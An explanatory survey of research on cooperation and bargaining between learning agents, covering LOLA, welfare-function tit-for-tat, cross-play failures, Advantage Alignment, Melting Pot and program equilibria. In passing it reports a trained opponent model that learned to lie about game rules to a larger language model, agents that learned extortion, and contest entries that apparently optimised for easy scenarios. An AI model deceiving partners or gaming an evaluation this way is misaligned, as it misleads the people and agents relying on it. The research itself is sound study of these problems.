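Two studies in 2021 looked for bargaining failures in agents that learn. In a working draft from March, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents to play asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky repeatedly. In November, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues extended the work to four games and tried a remedy. Both teams used learning methods that had already produced cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so ordinary selfish learning could not explain any failure.

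They also tested agents in *cross-play*, which pairs an agent with a partner from a different training run. Researchers often use *self-play* instead, where they train two agents together and report how well that pair plays. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had already used cross-play in a fully cooperative game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), as an easy way to estimate whether agents could coordinate with people they had never met. Cross-play is the more realistic test for companies that train their agents separately from one another.

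### Learning to shape the partner's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed one of the two methods, known as LOLA. An agent's policy is a set of adjustable numbers, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2, which determine how likely the agent is to take each action. Together they fix the expected payoffs V₁ and V₂. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its own numbers in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest, as if its partner would never change:

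θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

The gradient ∇₁V₁ measures how much V₁ changes for a small change in each of agent 1's numbers, and δ is the step size.

A LOLA agent allows for the fact that its partner is learning too. It assumes that the partner will take a naive step, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, and tries to maximise its own payoff after that step. To a first approximation, this payoff is:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

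Agent 1 can influence Δθ₂, because what the partner learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, with ∇₂V₁ held fixed, gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much agent 1's own policy affects that change. It pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches the partner to act in agent 1's favour.

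The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can produce cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose agent 1 copies its partner's last move with probability *m* and otherwise defects, while the partner cooperates with probability *y*. Over many rounds, agent 1 averages −2 + 2*y* − *my* and the partner averages −2 − *y* + 2*my*. A naive agent 1 accounts only for the points it loses by copying, so it lowers *m*. But the partner's gradient is 2*m* − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate if agent 1 copies more than half the time and to defect if agent 1 copies less. The LOLA term is 2η(2 − *m*), which is always positive, so it raises *m*. If *m* and *y* are both ½, it outweighs the naive term whenever η is above 1/6.

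In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged a payoff of −1.98 per round, almost the −2 each player gets when both always defect. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 each gets when both always cooperate. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

*COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA as inconsistent. Each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each therefore tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. Even so, most LOLA agents that trained together in Bach or Stravinsky reached a deal.

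### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

The second method extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperation takes a long sequence of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, call it approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

1. During training, the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs, and a selfish policy to use as punishment.
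2. In play, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have by making the cooperative move. This amount is the *debit*.
3. When the debits add up to more than a threshold, the agent switches to the punishment policy. It punishes for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, by a margin set in advance.
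4. It then clears the total and returns to cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1, a debit of 1. In each round of mutual defection that follows, that player gets 1 point less than under mutual cooperation. If the punishment must take away at least 1.5 times the debit, it lasts two rounds.

Because the agent measures gains, it doesn't punish a partner that reaches the same outcome by another route. In a coin-collecting game, Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a stricter agent, which switched permanently to the selfish policy after any departure from the expected move. Two such agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two selfish agents, while two tit-for-tat agents averaged 63.

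The original method assumes that every way of cooperating splits the gains in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich recognised that agents would otherwise also have to coordinate on a split, and left that problem to others. They noted that a designer could replace the sum of payoffs with another objective and keep the rest of the algorithm.

Both 2021 studies did so, giving some agents the utilitarian rule and others an inequity-averse rule, which is the sum of payoffs minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. If the penalty is large enough, the inequity-averse rule selects the equal split at S. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues chose these two rules largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them, and didn't claim that the rules were especially good accounts of fairness.

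### Results in Bach or Stravinsky

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues ran each kind of training 40 times. For LOLA, they then drew 40 random pairs of agents from different runs. In the game, B is worth (4, 1), S is worth (2, 2), and failing to match is worth nothing. The average payoffs per round were:

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
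| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA agents that trained together nearly always settled close to one of three arrangements: B every round, S every round, or alternation. LOLA has no welfare function for choosing among these, so different runs settled on different ones. In cross-play, an agent that had settled on B could be paired with one that had settled on S. The average payoffs of 1.30 and 0.70 are about the same as those in the game's mixed equilibrium, where each player randomises independently.

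Two companies could use the same algorithm, have no view about fairness, and still end up with incompatible agents. Specifying a welfare function mostly solves this problem. Utilitarian agents from different training runs lost very little when paired with each other, and inequity-averse agents lost nothing.

But specifying different welfare functions made the outcome worse than LOLA's. A utilitarian agent paired with an inequity-averse one averaged zero, regardless of which player used which rule. When the row agent is utilitarian, each agent holds out for the deal it prefers. When the rules are swapped, each chooses the deal that is better for the other, and they still fail to match because neither adjusts.

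Tit-for-tat cannot break this deadlock. If the row agent plays B and expects B in return, a partner that plays S gets 0 instead of 1. The partner has gained nothing, so the row agent records no defection and keeps playing B. The partner keeps playing S for the same reason.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both methods typically cooperated in cross-play, and Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues report that every LOLA pair did. The welfare functions all select mutual cooperation in this game, so agents from different runs learn compatible behaviour. A researcher who tested only on the Prisoner's Dilemma could wrongly conclude that these methods had solved cooperation between separately trained agents.

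Utilitarian tit-for-tat agents sometimes learned the egalitarian outcome in Bach or Stravinsky, and the November study excluded those agents before making these comparisons. That makes the comparison between rules cleaner, but a company might not notice that its agent had learned a different rule from the one it intended.

### The asymmetric Coin Game

Agents make only one decision per round in a matrix game, but in Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both take every coin they can reach, each averages 0, so the game is a social dilemma. LOLA agents learned to collect their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when Foerster and colleagues made them estimate their partner's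 parameters from its behaviour instead of giving them the parameters.

In that game, the cooperative outcome is still obvious because each player should leave the other's coins alone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues built a version in which the cooperative outcome isn't obvious. Two coins appear at once. The players can collect the "Cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement" coin. Under the utilitarian rule, the players should always collect the Cooperation coin. Under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the player who benefits less can sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

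To compare games with different payoffs, the study uses a normalised score. For each welfare function *w* in the experiment, it calculates how far a pair got from failure towards the best possible result, and keeps the highest answer:

score = max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)] / [*w*(best) − *w*(failure)]

In Bach or Stravinsky, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, because each is ideal under one of the rules, and (0, 0) scores 0. A pair that matched on B half the time and failed to match the other half would average (2, 0.5) and score 0.5. The score therefore measures waste, regardless of who gets the larger share.

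On this measure, agents in the two bargaining games did slightly worse with strangers that shared their welfare function, and much worse with strangers that didn't. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents scored as follows in cross-play, with the rules that each player accepts along the sides:

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
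| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian player 1 and an inequity-averse player 2 scored only 0.12, but they scored 0.92 when they swapped rules. This is probably because players clash only when one claims more than the other allows. Player 2 benefits less from the Cooperation coin. When it is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins that its utilitarian partner doesn't allow it to take. When it is utilitarian, it takes fewer coins than its partner would allow, so neither player has a reason to punish the other. Generosity can therefore prevent conflict in this game, unlike in Bach or Stravinsky.

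An agent playing tit-for-tat therefore overlooks the disagreement in Bach or Stravinsky, but in the asymmetric Coin Game it mistakes the disagreement for cheating and retaliates.

The LOLA results from this game are weaker evidence. Nearly all the LOLA agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, and the researchers labelled the slightly less egalitarian ones "utilitarian" for the comparison. Pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label, as one would expect from agents that barely differed. The researchers also dropped runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins competently.

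### Agents that can change norms

The November study's remedy is to give an agent more than one idea of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues define a norm as a prescribed behaviour, a test for violations, and a punishment for them. A *norm-adaptive* policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far.

Their version of tit-for-tat takes a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent begins with any member of the set. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, it draws again from its own set. It punishes only if it detects defection. An agent that checked for defection first would punish a partner for having a different idea of fairness.

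In Bach or Stravinsky, pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. Otherwise, they came close to the best available payoffs. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequity-averse player accepted either rule, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian player did.

Drawing at random works well with two rules but would become slow with many. If an agent drew one of 20 equally likely rules each round, it would fail 19 times on average before matching a partner that insisted on one of them. The study suggests giving more weight to rules that the partner is likely to be using, which requires some knowledge of the partner.

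Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues also say that replacing a single welfare function with a set that includes it leaves neither player worse off. That is true if the partner insists on one welfare function, because the only alternative to following the partner is failure. But a player with a flexible partner can end up worse off, because it could have had its favourite deal every time by insisting on a single welfare function.

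### The announcement game

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues had already examined this temptation with a simple protocol. Each principal trains one tit-for-tat policy for every welfare function it is willing to accept. When the agents meet, they simultaneously announce which welfare functions they accept. If the lists overlap, both agents follow one of the shared welfare functions, chosen at random. If not, each agent uses its own default, which is utilitarian for the row player and inequity-averse for the column player.

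Each principal has to choose between listing both rules and listing only the one it prefers. In Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are:

| | Column lists both | Column insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row lists both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible agents average (3, 1.5), but that outcome isn't an equilibrium. If the other side stays flexible, row can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on B, and column can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on S. If the other side is sure to insist, each does better by being flexible, since row then gets 2 instead of 0 and column gets 1 instead of 0. This is a game of Chicken, where being flexible (listing both rules) is swerving, insisting is going straight, and (0, 0) is the crash. The principals still have to coordinate, now on who will be flexible instead of which concert to attend.

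The protocol can still reduce the losses. In the equilibrium where both principals randomise, each insists one time in three, so they fail one time in nine, and their average payoffs are about 2.67 and 1.33. These are twice the average payoffs in the game's mixed equilibrium without the protocol. But two principals that each expect the other to give way still get nothing.

As with the coin toss, the principals may bargain over the odds of the random draw. The draw can also be wasteful in games with intermediate deals. Suppose the available deals are (10, 1), (3, 3) and (7, 2.5). The utilitarian rule picks the first and the egalitarian rule picks the second. An even draw between them gives the players (6.5, 2) on average, and both would prefer (7, 2.5).

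None of this happens in a pure coordination problem. If two agents only need to choose the same data format, an agent that lists both formats gets the full payoff whatever the other announces. Flexibility lowers an agent's payoff only when the agents disagree about which deal is better.

### Robustness against exploitability

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues show that this trade-off extends beyond the protocol by deriving a general limit from the definition of equilibrium. If row's policy supports the deal at B, which gives column 1, the deal is stable only if column can't gain by switching to a policy that insists on S. Row's policy must therefore keep such a partner's payoff at 1 or less. By the same reasoning, a column policy that supports the deal at S must keep the payoff of a partner that insists on B at 2 or less. When these two policies meet, they get at most 3 points in total, 2 for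 row and 1 for column, while the deals they were trained for are worth 5 and 4 in total.

In general, if each agent follows an equilibrium policy for the rule it prefers, neither can get more than it would have got under the other's rule. A policy that did better against partners who insist on their own rule would have to let them gain by insisting, which would make it exploitable. Reliable communication doesn't remove this limit. The study overstates the limit by applying it to every pairing of the two rules. An agent trained for the deal that earns it less may follow its partner to the better one and exceed the limit. The argument does hold when each side favours itself, which is the case that causes trouble.

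Actual payoffs can be much lower than the limit. The study proves that, in a class of repeated games, each welfare function has optimal policies that punish one another indefinitely when they meet. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player's harshest punishment without randomising is to play B forever, and the column player's is to play S forever. If both do this, they get (0, 0). Each punishment is also identical to insisting on one's own favourite, so an observer could not tell which the agent was doing.

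The principals could avoid the trade-off by agreeing on a rule before training. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché recommend that principals choose learning algorithms that maximise a shared measure of welfare and punish a counterpart that deviates. The principals must first agree on that measure. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues expect agreement to be easy in toy games, but think that fully coordinating how to train complex systems would probably be intractable. They call for methods that capture most of the benefit with limited communication between principals.

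### What the experiments assume

In both studies, each agent had a correct model of the game and knew its partner's rewards. Deployed systems might lack these advantages. During play, an agent using tit-for-tat must know what its partner gained to calculate a debit. A company negotiating with a competitor would have to estimate those rewards, and the competitor would have reason to misreport them. An agent with wrong estimates could mistake a fair partner for a cheat or miss a real cheat.

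The experiments also had only two players, and the researchers chose the welfare functions and wrote the switching procedure by hand. A norm-adaptive agent can recognise only the ideas of fairness on its list. It has no way to handle a partner that shares its welfare function but holds different beliefs about the world. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles they should use to choose a deal, but they did not test this.

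These experiments may understate the problem because the paired agents came from the same research code, whereas competing companies would also use different networks and training procedures. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines such differences in a game called Yokai by pairing agents that differ in implementation as well as random seed.

Other assumptions may overstate the problem, because small networks trained from scratch share no culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can use shared cues to coordinate. In one game, two players are on a 9 × 9 board with several disks, and each player assigns every disk to one of the two players without talking. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With ten disks there would be 1,024 equilibria, but the obvious one is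 for each disk to go to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a strategy that always follows that rule.

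## Do newer training methods work with unfamiliar partners?

The agents in the 2021 studies failed in cross-play because different training runs had settled on different deals. Researchers have since found better ways to train agents to cooperate, and some of these agents do well with partners they never trained with. But nearly all the evidence comes from social dilemmas and pure coordination problems. The main experiments leave out games like asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the 2021 agents did worst.

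### Other-play and arbitrary conventions

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine, since they can learn to match on any of them. But strangers have no way to know which of the nine to choose, so if they choose among them at random, they score 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. If both pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

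*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced a training method that finds the odd lever. It starts from a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave it unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In each training game, the method picks a symmetry φ at random and applies it to the partner's policy. The agent learns to maximise

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

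where J is the payoff the two players share and π₁ and π₂ are their policies. A convention like "pull the third lever" fails against a partner whose levers are in a different order, so training eliminates it. "Pull the lever that pays 0.9" works in any order.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. Each row below covers twelve agents, which differed in random seed, network design or both:

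| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One standard agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play also helped agents cooperate with people. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

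Shuffling doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which players who match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Other-play rates the two conventions equally, but a player who repeats won't match a partner who switches. Someone also has to supply the symmetries for other-play, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns a broader set of them in Hanabi. And if two options are identical, as with the data formats earlier, neither stands out, so two strangers choosing once still match only half the time.

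Other-play isn't designed for conflicts of interest. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, swapping the two options would turn a deal worth (4, 1) into one worth (2, 2), so the swap isn't a symmetry. With no symmetries to shuffle, other-play becomes ordinary self-play. It also assumes that both players receive the same reward, so a company would first have to combine the two payoffs with a welfare function. Companies with different ideas of fairness have deliberately given their agents different goals, and other-play only removes accidental differences between agents with the same goal.

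### Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping, the approach that began with LOLA, applies to players with different rewards. LOLA requires too much computation for large networks, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. Some later methods simulate the partner's learning more carefully, and others treat the whole training process as one long game in which each move is a change of policy.

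Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result from the same situation. Standard reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round *t* with

A₁(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds] × A₂(t)

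where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum in brackets is positive and the term favours actions that help the partner. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt the partner.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner, and that βγ is 1. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to +1, the adjusted advantage of cooperating is −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so agent 1 learns to cooperate. If they add up to −1, the adjusted advantage is −1.5 and agent 1 learns to defect. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat.

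Duque and colleagues also tested the method on a negotiation game. Two players bid between 0 and 5 for each item, and a player who bids *p* for an item worth *v* receives

*p* × *v* / max(5, sum of both bids)

To see what kind of game this is, take two items, one worth 5 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other worth 1 and 5. A cooperative player bids 5 for the item it values more and 1 for the other. A greedy player bids 5 for both. The formula then gives:

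| | Cooperative | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| **Greedy** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3.00, 3.00 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with one obvious cooperative outcome, in which each player gets most of the item it values more. Players also always reach a deal, because Duque and colleagues changed an earlier version of the game so that every negotiation yields some payoff.

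The baselines were fixed strategies and agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO agents that maximised their own payoffs bid high for everything. Those that maximised the sum of payoffs cooperated with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against a player that always bid high. Each comparison matched agents from ten training runs of one method against agents from ten runs of another, so the Advantage Alignment agents could cope with at least some partners from outside their own training run. However, training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues used each agent's best saved version instead of its last.

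The new term provably has no effect once the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. This is reassuring in a game with one good equilibrium, but in Bach or Stravinsky, a pair that has settled on either B or S gets no push towards the other. Different runs could still end up with incompatible agents, as they did with LOLA.

With more than two players, the rule adds up the other players' advantages, as in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). It therefore treats a point as equally valuable whichever of them receives it. Welfare functions differ in whether they make this assumption.

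### Training language models to cooperate

Language models have already learned from a huge number of human examples, so they might keep cooperating where small networks don't. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training several families of open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised its own payoff. They disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma by calling the moves A and B. The models were fairly cooperative at first, but training made them greedy in this game and in two others.

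The second game, Split No-Comm, is a bidding game like the one above, with hats, books and balls. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Together they do best by telling the truth about their hands and giving all the coins to the player who values them more. If they do this and take turns winning, each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all the coins, each gets five and averages 27.5.

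Piche and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with Advantage Alignment. To make the agents more robust, they had each one practise against earlier versions of itself as well as the current one. The average payoffs per round were:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
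| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 against 86.5 | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Cooperative against greedy | 68.3 against 141.7 | 17.5 against 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperative | 134.0 against 102.7 | 44.9 against 37.1 |

The greedy and cooperative agents followed fixed rules in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split they were language models, with the greedy ones trained on their own payoffs and the cooperative ones on the sum of both players' payoffs. The last row shows that Advantage Alignment agents took some advantage of partners that never retaliated, so they are reciprocal rather than generous.

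A harder test is to train an opponent against a fixed agent and see whether it finds a weakness. An opponent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that Piche and colleagues set to low reasoning effort, learned to lie about the rules. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. An opponent trained the same way against an Advantage Alignment agent found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate.

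These are good results with unfamiliar partners, but they don't test cross-play between cooperative agents. Piche and colleagues always paired learned agents from runs with the same seed number, so the scores for two Advantage Alignment agents measure how each one plays with itself. Two of the eight training runs also produced greedy agents, and with the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

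The games also make fairness easy. In Trust-and-Split, giving the coins to whoever values them more creates the most value, and it also splits that value evenly over time because each player can expect to win half the hands. A utilitarian company and an egalitarian one would therefore train for the same behaviour. If one player won three quarters of the hands, the same policy would give it an average of 75 and the other 25, and the two companies could disagree about which behaviour to train for.

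Like tit-for-tat, the method requires knowing the partner's payoffs, but only during training. It also helps only if companies choose to use it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a drawback of fine-tuning in general, which relies on well-meaning developers or users.

### Adapting to a partner during the game

Even the flexible agents from 2021 relied on a hand-written switching procedure. Training an agent to recognise its partner's strategy during play comes closer to providing what those agents lacked. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train agents that learn to adapt without such a procedure.

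Their agents play Prisoner's Dilemma games of 100 rounds and can remember the whole game. In half the games, the partner is another learning agent. In the other half, the partner follows a simple fixed strategy, with one probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers draw these five probabilities at random, and the agent has to work out from its partner's moves what kind of partner it has.

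Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other, even though each maximised only its own payoff. Weis and colleagues explain this with a chain of experiments:

1. They trained an agent against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this adaptable agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means rewarding the partner's cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains.
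3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each made the other more cooperative, first within a game and then permanently as training continued.

An agent can extort its partner by, for example, copying the partner's cooperation 60% of the time and otherwise defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, the partner's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it −1.8 per round instead of the −2 from mutual defection. The extortionist gets −0.6. If both agents try to extort each other, each has to offer some cooperation to get any in return, and adapting to each other's offers leads them to cooperate more.

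Removing either part of the training eliminated the effect. Agents that practised only against another learning agent ended up defecting. Agents that received a description of their partner at the start of each game also ended up defecting, apparently because they no longer had to learn to adapt during play.

An agent that adapts within a game should cope better with Bach or Stravinsky than the rigid agents of 2021. If its partner plays S every round, it can notice and do the same. But like the norm-adaptive agents, it would give an opponent a reason to insist on the deal that opponent prefers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two extortionists can get more from each other only by cooperating more, whereas in Bach or Stravinsky an agent can extort by refusing to give up its preferred option. If both agents have learned to refuse, they get nothing. The main experiments use only the Prisoner's Dilemma,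 so we don't know whether continued training would teach one of them to give way. The experiments also don't test how a finished agent plays with a learning agent from a separate run.

### Melting Pot

Each of these studies used its own games and partners, which makes the results hard to compare. Melting Pot addresses this with a shared test suite. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios, and the suite now has more than 250. Researchers can train their agents in a game's physical setting, called a substrate, but not with the partners used in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) justifies this rule by arguing that agents trained together can overfit to one another, so improvement within the group may not carry over to other partners.

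Duque and colleagues tested an Advantage Alignment agent in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which seven players eat apples that stop growing back if the players strip a bush bare. Five of the players were copies of the agent, and the other two were greedy bots it had never played with. The score was the average payoff of the five copies, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1. The best of its ten training runs averaged 1.63, and no other method averaged more than 0.94.

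The winning agents guarded their bushes and attacked players who came near. With a higher value of β, most runs produced more considerate agents that left some apples on every bush. These agents did best as a group, but the greedy bots exploited them, and they scored poorly in the test.

*Melting Pot Contest* is the organisers' report on a 2023 competition meant to test how well agents adapt their cooperative skills to new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular substrates (game environments). A later competition, *The Concordia Contest*, used language models.

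Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later analysed the results in *Beyond the high score*, using a statistical model that estimates each entry's social abilities from how well it did in scenarios with different demands. The top entries tended to earn their high scores in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation, while some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better cooperators. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have optimised for the scenarios where cooperation mattered least.

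According to a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), Melting Pot contains complex mixed-motive coordination games as well as social dilemmas, so researchers could use it to study competing ideas of fairness. But they would need a measure other than average payoff, because an agent that insists on its favourite deal earns a high average payoff whenever the bots it meets are flexible.

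## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's programs?

Learning agents find out about a partner by playing with it. A program can also examine another program before either acts. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what players could achieve this way and called the result *program equilibrium*.

In a *program game*, each player of an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as usual. In a program equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that such games could model companies designing AI agents, smart contracts, or language models that act on human-written prompts.

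In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's choice has no effect on what the other player does, so defecting is always best. In the program game, switching to a defecting program may change the other program's action, so cooperation can be worthwhile even if the players meet only once.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get −1 each. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets −2 at best, so neither gains by switching. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

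The equilibrium is fragile. If one company's programmer renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, although they would behave identically in every other respect. Two companies could use this method only if they agreed on the exact text beforehand.

### Cooperating on proof

A second program, which Bárász and colleagues published in 2014 as FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Its choice depends on what it can prove about the other program, not on how that program is written. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

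Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Both proof searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be the statement "these two programs cooperate with each other".

1. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes C true. This follows from their source code, so the proof system can prove the sentence "if C is provable, then C is true".
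2. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system of this kind can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C itself.
3. So C has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The second step uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then C is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, and by combining the two it can prove C. By step 1, C is then true. So if L is provable, C is true, which is L itself, and we have therefore proved L. Since L is provable, C is true. The system can carry out this argument too, so it has a proof of C.

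A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Oesterheld notes that Andrew Critch solved this problem in 2019 by showing that two FairBots still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to some large length, such as a million characters.

Small changes in a program's design can reverse the result. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examine a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it looks more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

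Duclaux and colleagues also solve the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets this trusting program. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, and also turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates, but the opponent would defect, which is impossible. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, which gives the trusting program's owner the worst payoff in the game.

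Proofs like these are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines.

### Simulating the opponent

Cooper and colleagues point out that if the other program contains a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of reasoning about it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent with its own source code as input and copies the opponent's action.

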